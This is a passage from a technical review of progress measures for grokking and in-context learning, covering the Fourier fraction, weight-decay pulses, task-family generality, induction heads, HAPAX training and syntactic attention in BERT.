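Recovery also became worse when the team fitted the HMM directly to validation accuracy, even though validation accuracy defines the transitions. If the HMM can't find the transitions there, a low score for another measure doesn't show that the measure lacks information about them. The abstract describes the result as hinting at limitations of the HMM-based method.

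A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network learns two languages, and its accuracy on each rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% over 1,000 steps. If the second transition starts 5,000 steps after the first, average accuracy stays at 50% for 4,000 steps. An HMM can easily identify that level as a phase in which the network has learned one language. If the second transition starts only 500 steps after the first, average accuracy looks like this:

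| Steps since the first transition began | First language | Second language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average passes through 50% without levelling off, so the HMM has no middle level to detect. But the average rises twice as fast while both languages are improving, so a method that looked for changes in slope could recover the boundaries. Fitting each language's accuracy separately could also recover them. Running either method on the same checkpoints would help show how much of the drop across the 53 measures comes from the HMM.

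The ranking is more informative than the size of the drop, since all the measures were evaluated with the same kind of model. It may still favour measures whose curves an HMM can fit easily. For instance, prediction entropy on held-out inputs can be high and steady while a network is only memorising, then low and steady once it has generalised. A measure that rose gradually with the circuit could contain more information about learning and still rank lower.

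Comparing so many measures also makes it likely that some will rank highly by chance. If all 53 were equally good and ranked at random, about two would reach the top ten in each of two independent conditions, since 53 × (10/53)² ≈ 1.9. With four independent conditions, the expected number in the top ten every time falls to 0.07. The best confirmation would be to score only the three leading measures on new runs. Until then, prediction entropy is the natural measure to try first, because it needs no labels and far less computation than the LLC.

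### Following features while the loss stays flat

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked two measures of a network's hidden layer without using an HMM. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 31 on 768 of the 961 pairs, and held out the other 193. Each of the 20 runs had new starting weights and a new random split.

They call one of the measures the Fourier fraction. For each hidden neuron j, let h_j(a,b) be its activation on the pair (a,b), let m_j be its average over all pairs, and let m_j(a+b) be its average over the pairs with the same sum as (a,b). Then

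A = Σ (m_j(a+b) − m_j)² / Σ (h_j(a,b) − m_j)²,

where both sums run over all neurons and all pairs. A value of 1 means that every neuron responds only to the sum, and 0 means that the averages for different sums are all the same.

The name comes from the fact that any function of a + b is a constant plus a combination of waves in a + b. But the formula doesn't require waves or key frequencies. Pairs with the same sum have the same label, so anyone with the activations and labels for all the pairs can compute the fraction. The fraction is less specific to a circuit than restricted loss, and a high value is compatible with either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

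The fraction also isn't a percentage of completion. Take a neuron that squares the sum of two waves, where A is the angle for the first number and B the angle for the second:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B).

Only cos(A+B) depends on the sum alone. The average squares of the four waves are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, so its share of the total is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that even an ideal network of such neurons, with the largest possible margins, scores only 0.4. A random direction in the space of possible responses scores about 0.03 on average for this modulus.

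The other measure, a train-only refit, is a linear probe fitted on the training pairs at successive checkpoints and tested on the held-out pairs. The probe is fitted with ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

The results below cover updates 4,500 to 12,000, a period chosen before the 20 runs started.

| Quantity | Result across the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% at every update |
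| Training loss | Varied by 6.3% to 7.8% within a run |
| Fourier fraction | Rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12 |
| Refit's held-out accuracy | First recorded at 90% at update 6,500 |
| Network's held-out accuracy | Rose from 0% to between 91.7% and 98.4% |
| Network first reached 90% | Between updates 9,631 and 11,665 |

The refit therefore reached 90% earlier than the network did, by 3,131 to 5,165 updates, so the hidden layer could support correct answers on most new pairs before the network gave them.

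Training loss on this plateau was about 1.5, whereas it is close to zero on the usual plateau in grokking. Guessing would give 3.43. At a loss of 1.5, the network typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 22%, which is enough to be right every time if none of the other 30 answers has a higher probability. The training loss then depends only on how confident the network is in the right answers, and it can stay level while the hidden layer changes a great deal.

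The training method helps keep it level. Each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. Weight decay also limits the norm of the readout to about 1/0.2 = 5, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by enlarging those weights.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the settings and the period using held-out accuracy in earlier runs, then fixed both before the 20 runs began. This makes the 20 runs a fair test of that recipe, but they don't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also applied a stricter test to separate groups of ten one-layer networks, requiring most of the rise in held-out accuracy to happen during a flat stretch of the loss. Nine of the ten networks passed with modulus 23, four with modulus 31, and none with 47, 61 or 101. Networks with three to five hidden layers passed in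 117 of 120 runs at modulus 31. With the same recipe, none passed when the modulus was 23 or when the layers were twice as wide. None passed with a simpler update rule for the hidden layers either. Those networks still generalised, but their loss kept falling while they did.

They also prove that flat loss, changing features and late generalisation can occur together when training starts from specially constructed weights. One proof requires at least p(p² + 3)/2 hidden neurons, or 515,302 for p = 101, about a thousand times as many as in the experiments. In another, the refit is accurate from the first update although the Fourier fraction stays on the order of 1/p, so a low fraction doesn't rule out useful features.

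In a transformer, the refit lagged behind the network instead of leading it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-block transformer to add modulo 113, with nearly the same layout as Nanda's network. The Fourier fraction of the activations entering the readout rose by 0.78 to 0.83, but the refit reached 50% held-out accuracy later than the transformer in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. Ridge regression gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies in the labels, but the activations contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point.

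When restricted to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data, the refit generalised before the network in every run, by a median of 700 updates. The network's own logits had about the same lead when restricted to those frequencies, so the lead came from filtering out memorised terms rather than from fitting a better readout. A researcher who didn't know that the network used Fourier frequencies would have had only the unrestricted refit, which gave no advance sign of generalisation.

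## Choosing tasks that can support a claim of generality

Most direct comparisons between general measures and a known circuit use modular addition, as do many first tests of new measures. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for example, proposes a ratio that rises as a network's logits for inputs with the same answer move closer together and farther from those for other inputs. The ratio depends on logits and labels, so in principle researchers could compute it for any classifier. But the paper's grokking experiment uses only one task, addition modulo 37, with 703 pairs. On that task, it finds the same dynamics in a two-layer network trained with squared error and a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy.

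A progress measure's formula may apply to many tasks, but only experiments can show whether a rise or fall in the measure means the same thing on each one. Those experiments give stronger evidence of generality when they cover more distinct tasks, but papers often cover fewer distinct tasks than they appear to.

### When several tasks are really one

A task family is a set of tasks that share the structure a network could exploit. By this definition, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo a prime nearly form one family.

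The reason is that the network receives each input number as an arbitrary symbol with its own learned vector. Before training, the vector for 5 is no closer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 90, so consistently renaming the numbers would leave the learning problem unchanged. The discrete-logarithm order that Sivasankar used for multiplication networks is a renaming of this kind, and it turns multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 113 into addition modulo 112. Only 225 of the 12,769 pairs contain a zero. On all the others, learning to multiply modulo 113 is the same task as learning to add modulo 112, and a measure that doesn't depend on the names of the numbers can't distinguish the two.

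The same renaming turns division into subtraction. Subtracting b is the same as adding −b, so one more renaming turns subtraction into addition if the network has separate vectors for its first and second inputs. If both inputs share their vectors, as in Nanda's transformer, the network also has to negate the second number's angle, which only flips the sign of a sine. A measure's success on all four operations is therefore closer to passing one test with a few variations than to passing four separate tests.

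Tasks that look different can have the same structure. Six of Sivasankar's nine tasks involve groups, which are sets with an operation for combining two elements, where combining with any element can be undone by combining with another. In one of these groups, each element is a pair of remainders, one modulo 4 and one modulo 5, and the network adds each part separately. Each pair corresponds to exactly one number from 0 to 19, so the task is equivalent to addition modulo 20. For example, (3, 2) stands for 7 and (1, 4) for 9, and their sum, (0, 1), stands for 16. Another of the groups is equivalent to addition modulo 72 in the same way, and three more of the nine tasks are multiplication modulo a prime. More than half of the nine therefore belong to the modular-addition family.

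Varying the task within a family is still useful. In Sivasankar's multiplication networks, the synchronisation signal appeared on the plateau in 18 of 20 runs with modulus 59 and in 17 of the 19 runs that produced a signal with modulus 97. With modulus 113, it appeared on the plateau in only 12 of 20 runs, and in seven others it appeared at the transition or later. Someone who had tested only modulus 59 would have overestimated how often the signal precedes the transition. Testing more moduli can reveal that a signal is unreliable within a family, but it can't show what would happen on a task with a different structure.

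### What other families add

Composing permutations is a different task because the order of the inputs matters, so no renaming can turn it into addition, where order never matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Neurons can also synchronise at a different stage of training. They did so before the network had finished memorising its training data in half of Sivasankar's 20 runs on permutations of five objects, but in only two of the 59 multiplication runs with a signal.

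Tests on another group revealed a gap in the measure. The symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon consist of 16 rotations and 16 reflections, and the order in which they are combined matters here too. The group's own representations reached the fixed threshold sooner than random orderings of the answers did, but this advantage disappeared when Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level from both. About half the strength of the networks' activation patterns lay in one-dimensional representations, which the measure ignores for groups of this kind. Tests on multiplication could not have revealed this problem, because all of multiplication's representations are one-dimensional and the measure counts them.

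Sparse parity requires the network to find the relevant inputs, whereas in modular addition both inputs always matter. With three relevant positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. Merrill's group found that the circuit may also form later relative to the transition than it does in modular addition.

These three families are still similar, because in each one a short, exact rule that comes from a group determines every label. Even in sparse parity, the label depends on whether the sum of a few bits is odd, which is addition modulo 2. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adds a task called parity matching, in which a network decides whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. This is also addition modulo 2, since the sum is even exactly when the parities match.

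Formal-language tasks differ more from modular arithmetic. In Dyck-1, a network has to keep a running count of open parentheses, and the count doesn't wrap round. In SCAN, it has to write out a sequence of up to 13 symbols instead of choosing a single answer. However, exact rules still generate all the data in both tasks.

Images and ordinary text have no such rules, so including them would most widen the range of tasks on which a measure has been tested. But these tasks usually have no fully understood circuit to check the measure against, and natural grokking can be hard to produce on them. Chou and colleagues write that clean grokking typically doesn't arise in real-world training and that researchers induce it with unusual recipes. They explain the apparent grokking on MNIST this way. The tasks that would provide the best evidence of generality are therefore the hardest to interpret,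 since the best-understood tasks are the most alike.

A measure can also be general across tasks but restricted to one type of network. Li et al. (2026), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, track the pretraining of mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The metrics require no test set or particular task, but they only work on models with experts because they compare the pathways that training examples take through them.

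The table shows which families some of the main studies used.

| Study | Modular arithmetic | Permutations and other groups | Parity | Formal languages | Images, text and other natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition | | | | |
| Clauw and colleagues | Addition | | | | |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Four operations | | | | |
| *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* | Addition, plus a multilingual version | | | | |
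| Barak and colleagues | | | Sparse parity | | |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Addition | Permutations | | | |
| Sivasankar | Multiplication | Six groups | | | |
| Truong | Addition, multiplication | | Parity | | |
| Lin and Wang | Addition | | Parity matching, sparse parity | | |
| Xu | Six operations, in earlier work | | | SCAN, Dyck-1 | |
| Liu and colleagues | Addition | | | | Digits, film reviews, molecules |
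| Golechha | | | | | Digits, film reviews |
| Chou and colleagues | Addition | Permutations | Sparse parity | | Digits, photographs |
| Li et al. | | | | | Language-model pretraining |

Eleven of these 14 studies use modular arithmetic, and three use only ordinary modular arithmetic. A high rank among the 53 measures is therefore evidence about one task family. Chou's group covers the most task families in the table.

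### How much twelve successes prove

The following calculation is original and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a measure succeeds on 12 out of 12 tasks, four from each of three families. If the measure fails on a share q of all tasks and the 12 tasks are independent, the probability of 12 successes is (1 − q)¹². This falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

The results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level. But if tasks from the same family always succeed or fail together, the experiment has produced only three independent results, and the upper bound rises to

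q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

The right answer is probably in between. A standard rough correction for clustered data divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per family and r is the correlation between results within a family. With m = 4 and r = 0.5, the 12 tasks count as 4.8 independent tasks, and the bound is about 46%.

Running more seeds makes the result for each task more certain but doesn't add any tasks. Even if the families were completely independent, getting the bound below 10% would take 29 families without a single failure. That is more than this literature has studied, so counting successes can't establish broad generality at this scale. We would learn more from one new family chosen because the measure seems likely to fail there than from another ten moduli.

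Both bounds assume that the tasks are a random sample from the population that the claim is about, so neither holds if the researchers chose the three families because networks grok on them. For example, a measure that responds only to weight decay removing memorised answers could succeed on all 12 tasks and still be useless on tasks that networks learn without memorising first. Adding more grokking tasks would not reveal this.

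### A law that failed on another architecture

Truong's work on effective rank includes a convincing result that failed to generalise. When he held the weight norm of his two-layer networks at different multiples of its usual value, a larger norm always led to a lower final rank in the embedding. He calls this the depth law, because the norm seemed to set how deeply the embedding was compressed. The Spearman correlation between norm and final rank, which compares only the order of the values, was −1.0 for both addition and multiplication modulo 59. For multiplication he used seven norm settings, and a perfect ordering in this direction would arise by chance with probability 1 in 5,040.

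Multiplying modulo 59 is almost the same task as adding modulo 58, so the result on multiplication was weaker evidence of generality than it appeared. Truong then ran a more demanding test by changing the architecture. In what he describes as a pre-registered test of generality, he repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer that added modulo 59. The correlation between norm and final rank was +0.14 in the embedding (p = 0.66) and +0.42 in the output matrix, and neither was statistically significant. In the activations it was +0.82, which was significant but in the opposite direction to the law.

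The law also depended on how he controlled the norm. In two-layer networks where ordinary weight decay set the norm, the correlation between the norm and the final rank was +0.4 instead of −1.0.

The transformer experiment was fairly small. Only 16 of its 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% held-out accuracy, and Truong also left out runs whose rank was still falling when training stopped. The experiment could have missed a weak relationship, but its results aren't compatible with a near-perfect ordering like the one in the two-layer networks.

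Another of his findings did carry over to transformers, though the effect was smaller. In 92% of the usable transformer cases, the embedding's rank at the transition was higher than its final value. The median ratio was 1.34, compared with about 3.3 in the two-layer networks. The experiment therefore showed that one result holds on both architectures and another doesn't, which testing a third arithmetic operation would have been unlikely to show.

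Because Truong kept the task the same, a change of task can't explain why the law failed. Xu's comparison is harder to interpret because the networks differed as well as the tasks. One of Xu's signals, the share of weight movement along a single direction, fell before the transition on Dyck-1 and modular arithmetic but not on SCAN. The SCAN network was an encoder–decoder transformer with about 1.5 million parameters, while the other two tasks used transformers without separate encoders and decoders, with about 150,000 and 290,000 parameters. Xu argues that this variety rules out architectural coincidence as an explanation for signals that work on every task. That is reasonable, but the signal's failure on SCAN could be due to the task, the architecture or the size of the network.

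The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight updates, can cause the same confusion. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) trained networks to add modulo 97, by default using SGD with momentum for MLPs and AdamW with fairly strong weight decay for transformers. A measure that behaved differently in these two set-ups might be responding to the architecture, the optimiser or the weight decay. According to Truong's account of the paper's results, the two architectures' grokking delays differed by a factor of only 1.11 once the settings matched.

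### Weight-decay pulses on three tasks

Lin and Wang looked for a change that recurs across tasks by disturbing the training process and seeing how it responds. At a checkpoint on the plateau, they raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and let training continue. They call this a pulse. The response is the change in the time at which the network reaches a chosen held-out accuracy:

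ΔT = T(with pulse) − T(without pulse).

A negative value means the pulse made the network generalise sooner. They ran ten branches from each checkpoint, changing weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in either direction. Every branch started from the same saved weights, optimiser state and random-number state, so only the pulse differed.

They repeated this every 25 epochs along the plateau for three tasks.

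| | Parity matching | Sparse parity | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two numbers from 0 to 47 | 50 bits, of which three matter | Two numbers modulo 67 |
| Training examples | 304, including repeats | 550 | 570 |
| Network | MLP with four hidden layers | MLP with four hidden layers | One hidden layer, with embeddings shared between input and output |
| Usual weight decay | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
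| Runs analysed | 30 | 24 | 16 |

In all, they trained 239,260 branches. Early on the plateau, the responses had no stable order, and a stronger pulse could speed up generalisation less than a weaker one or even delay it. Later, the responses became ordered, with larger increases in weight decay making the network generalise sooner and larger reductions making it generalise later. In one parity-matching run, the order appeared at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when held-out accuracy was still at chance level and about 4,000 epochs before it reached 90%.

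To follow this development across runs, Lin and Wang fitted a straight line to the five responses in each direction and calculated R², the share of variation that the line explains. Five randomly ordered responses would give an average R² of 1/4, so they rescaled it:

corrected R² = (R² − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

This score, averaged over the 30 parity-matching runs, rose during training and approached 1 near the end of the plateau. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, so a gradual change in the norm doesn't explain the ordering, and tracking the norm alone would not have revealed it.

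The pulses also affected which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang took a disturbed and an undisturbed network when each first reached 95% held-out accuracy, then blended their weights in different proportions. If the held-out loss rises between the two networks, a barrier separates their solutions. Early pulses often led to a barrier, while later ones led to almost none but still changed when the network generalised. On modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the responses became ordered, so the two changes don't always coincide.

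Lin and Wang conclude that training settles into a course that small disturbances can speed up or slow down but not redirect. They call this canalisation, a term from embryology. A simpler explanation would be that late pulses leave less time for the networks to drift apart. To test this, they compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in parity-matching runs and followed the results for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses changed the direction of training and the later ones mostly didn't, which counts against the simpler explanation. However, this evidence comes from only three runs and a two-dimensional projection of the weight updates.

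The experiment uses the same pulses on all three tasks, which is a strength. A change of 0.25 is 5% of the usual weight decay for parity matching but 17% for sparse parity, so the pattern doesn't seem to require a carefully chosen pulse. But the responses can't serve as an early warning, because nobody knows ΔT until the branches have generalised, and the example run alone took 3,310 branches.

### Restricted loss on parity matching

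Lin and Wang also tested whether two established kinds of progress measure would reveal the transition on parity matching before it happened. They adapted restricted loss by arranging the logits for all 2,304 input pairs in a 48 × 48 grid. The correct answers form a checkerboard on this grid, because moving one step along either axis changes the answer. The restricted version keeps only the average logit and the checkerboard component, and the excluded version removes the checkerboard component.

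In all four runs Lin and Wang examined, restricted loss stayed near chance level for almost the whole plateau. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary held-out loss, compared with thousands of epochs before it in Nanda's main modular-addition run. Lin and Wang evaluated their networks every 25 epochs during this stage, so the lead lasted about two evaluations. Excluded loss kept falling and rose only around the transition.

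The measures based on Barak's work did no better. The distance of the weights from their starting values, relative to their initial size, levelled off early in training. In the last hidden layer, the share of activation strength in the checkerboard pattern stayed near zero until around the transition.

The solution became visible only around the transition, even though the measures used the correct rule, as with the sparse-parity networks that Merrill's group studied. The pulse responses show that something else changes earlier, but these measures don't detect it. Four runs of one network aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the task, the network's depth or its unusually strong weight decay.

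### What selecting runs does to a claim

All four of these runs came from a heavily selected group. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, and only 177 finished with at least 95% held-out accuracy. They kept the 105 of these in which the plateau lasted at least 5,000 epochs and accuracy rose from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs. The main analysis uses the first 30 of the 105 in order of seed. For sparse parity, they also required that accuracy never fall between evaluations as it rose from 60% to 99%, and 24 of 508 runs qualified.

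Lin and Wang had good practical reasons for this selection, since the experiment needs a long plateau to scan and a transition clear enough to date. They state their criteria openly, and taking the first 30 qualifying seeds prevented them from choosing the runs with the neatest responses. But the results describe about 10% of the parity-matching runs and 5% of the sparse-parity runs, not typical training on these tasks.

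Requiring a long plateau also makes long lead times more likely. Every plateau in these runs lasts at least 5,000 epochs, so an alarm that went off at a random moment on the plateau would have an average lead of at least 2,500. The ordering that appears 4,000 epochs early should therefore be compared with the length of the plateau. Selecting for long plateaus also makes the poor result for restricted loss more convincing, since its lead was only 50 epochs when a much longer lead was possible.

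Leaving out failures also hides false alarms. Suppose a measure raised an alarm in all 177 parity-matching runs that generalised and in 165 of the 823 that didn't. Only 52% of its alarms would be right, but a study of just the 105 qualifying runs would find no false alarms. Lin and Wang don't claim to have built an alarm, so this isn't an error in their work, but anyone who used their finding to build one would need to test it on the excluded runs.

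The modular-addition runs partly check whether selection created the pattern. Lin and Wang used seeds 1 to 16 without screening, and the pattern was very consistent, so selection probably didn't create it on that task. But modular addition is the only unscreened task, and it belongs to the family that researchers already know best.

Failures can be useful evidence, even when they follow a success. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) follows a modular-addition transformer until it loses some of its held-out accuracy. The correlation traps that Prakash and Martin saw in their collapsed MNIST network appear here too. The embedding and two attention matrices have essentially no traps before the decline, but seven, three and five afterwards. The heavy-tail exponent moved in opposite directions on the two tasks. The accuracies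 match those that Prakash and Martin report, so this may well be the same experiment and not an independent replication. Even so, training had to continue past the transition to show which of the two signals carried over between tasks.

### A procedure for testing generality

1. **Name the population of tasks.** "Small transformers trained with AdamW on operations in finite groups" is a population from which a researcher can draw tasks at random. Nobody has a comparable way to sample "all neural networks". A narrow claim with a random sample behind it is more useful than a broad one based on whichever tasks were convenient.

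2. **Vary the task structure, architecture, optimiser and regularisation separately.** Testing every combination of three tasks, two architectures, two optimisers and two kinds of regularisation takes 24 settings. Starting from one setting and changing one thing at a time takes six. This cheaper design can miss effects that appear only in combination, but it shows which change made a measure fail. Lin and Wang's additional test with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, shows what happens otherwise. The responses became fully ordered only close to the transition. But the architecture, batch size and share of training data had changed along with the penalty, so we can't tell which one caused the later ordering.

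3. **Include tasks without grokking and runs that fail.** On modular addition, a larger training set gives an easy control without the delay, though the amount of data changes too. For failures, take a random sample of all the runs before looking at their accuracy curves. If the method works only on runs with a clear plateau, report how many runs that excludes.

4. **Hold out a whole family.** Choose the formula, thresholds and any ordering of the inputs on some families, then apply them unchanged to another. Sivasankar first compared orderings with modulus 97 and then repeated the comparison with 59 and 113, which is a sound replication within a family. Xu went further by taking thresholds from modular arithmetic to SCAN and Dyck-1. If the measure fails on the held-out family and someone adjusts it, that family becomes part of the development set, and the revised measure needs a new one.

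5. **Report the failures with their settings.** Give results by family as well as an overall average, since 11 successes on modular arithmetic and one failure on parity would average to 92% and conceal the more important result. For each failure, say whether the signal was absent, late or in the wrong direction. Truong's +0.14 in the embedding and +0.82 in the activations are different kinds of failure, and only the second would lead someone relying on the depth law to the opposite conclusion.

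## Applying both kinds of measure to language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Most of that text appears only once, so the model has little chance to memorise it, and the loss on each new batch is close to the loss on held-out text. There is usually no long plateau with perfect training accuracy, and so no single transition whose timing could be measured.

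Averaging the loss over all tokens can still hide what a model learns. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 1,000. The average loss falls by 0.002, too little to see on an ordinary curve. If the model learns hundreds of such skills at different times, its loss can decline smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly.

Researchers also know only parts of these models' circuits. Restricted loss discards everything outside the known circuit, so it works only when that circuit accounts for nearly all of a network's performance. No one has identified such a circuit for a language model, so a mechanism-specific measure has to follow one component among many.

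### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

The best-studied component is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and takes information mainly from those with the most weight. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and the current token is A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in the text, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

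This takes two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current token. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its heads can compare the tokens at two positions but not the tokens that precede them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two properties. It attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measure prefix matching as follows:

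1. Draw s random tokens, r_1 to r_s.
2. Run the model on these tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last one.
3. At the second occurrence of each r_i, which is at position s + i, record the weight that the head gives to position i + 1. That position holds the token that followed r_i the first time.
4. Average these weights:

score = (1/(s − 1)) Σ A(s+i, i+1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1,

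where A(s+i, i+1) is the weight in step 3. A head that always attends to the right position scores 1. For s = 25, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.03. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict the next one from its knowledge of ordinary text.

The score is specific to one mechanism, because researchers had to discover induction heads before they could write the formula. But unlike restricted loss, which depends on key frequencies that differ from run to run, it doesn't require the finished network. All induction heads share the same attention pattern, so researchers can score every head at every checkpoint in any transformer whose attention weights they can read.

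A high score shows where a head attends but not what it does with the information. In one model that Şahin and colleagues trained, six of the ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely. Researchers counting induction heads therefore need to measure copying as well.

### The link to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues used prefix matching to study how language models learn to use their context. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the same period, prefix-matching scores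 rose and the loss curve had a small bump.

This is evidence that induction heads appear together with in-context learning, but not that they appear first. The team also changed the architecture so that each head could take account of the token before the one it was attending to, which makes one layer enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely do, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLP layers, deleting individual heads showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

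Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and only 14 or 15 checkpoints per run, and they describe their evidence on these models as mainly correlational. They also suggest an alternative explanation, that models learn around this time to combine information across layers, which might produce both induction heads and other ways of using context.

In comments published with the paper, Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. When his team replaced an induction head's attention with a simple matching rule, the rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by deleting the head. Matching two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The prefix-matching score therefore captures the main behaviour of such a head but not all of it.

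### Copying and few-shot learning

"In-context learning" more often means performing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. A model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that matter for few-shot tasks. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, taken from the activations of certain heads. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples. In GPT-J, an open language model, several heads with a large causal effect on these tasks did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

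Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a function-vector head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted the head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much the insertion raised the probability of the correct answer.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had between 5% and 15%. In most models, though, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were still related. Ablating the best induction heads can therefore damage few-shot learning by removing some function-vector heads too.

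Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little harm to few-shot accuracy as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Olsson's evidence about induction heads therefore applies mainly to that loss difference and doesn't carry over to few-shot learning in larger models.

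During training, some induction heads became function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If induction were a necessary step, an abrupt rise in prefix matching would be an early sign of few-shot learning.

### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues changed the training objective to test whether few-shot learning needs that abrupt rise. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if the two-token sequence ending in it has already appeared in the same context. An induction head could predict such tokens, so leaving them out removes much of the training signal for forming one. For a model with a billion parameters, HAPAX excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

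At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control that left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying accuracy came from which tokens were left out, not how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually.

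The HAPAX model could still learn from few-shot examples. Across 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When the team excluded prompts where this happened, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%. On the remaining prompts, both models began to learn the tasks at similar points in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model and still contributed to its performance on the tasks.

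Someone who monitored only prefix matching would therefore have missed the development of few-shot learning in the HAPAX model. The loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens would have been more misleading, because it seemed to deteriorate during training. On tokens that an induction head couldn't predict, that difference was about the same in the two models, and neither showed a sudden jump. A general measure can thus mainly reflect one mechanism if the data contain many tokens that the mechanism predicts well.

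Induction may still play a part in few-shot learning, because HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison uses one seed, although two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. The results count most clearly against the claim that models need the abrupt transition to learn these tasks.

### Syntactic attention structure

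The same kind of intervention gave a different result for grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with the adjective "ugly" and another with the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

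To measure how closely attention follows grammatical structure, researchers use the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on grammatically. They then calculate the unlabeled attachment score, the share of words for which the guess is correct, on 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammatical structure. They can compute the score at any checkpoint, but they need a theory of grammar and annotated sentences, and they must already know that attention heads can follow grammatical relations. The score doesn't show how the model uses the structure.

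The score jumped during a brief period of training, at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, began to improve sharply soon afterwards. To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t that maximises

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)],

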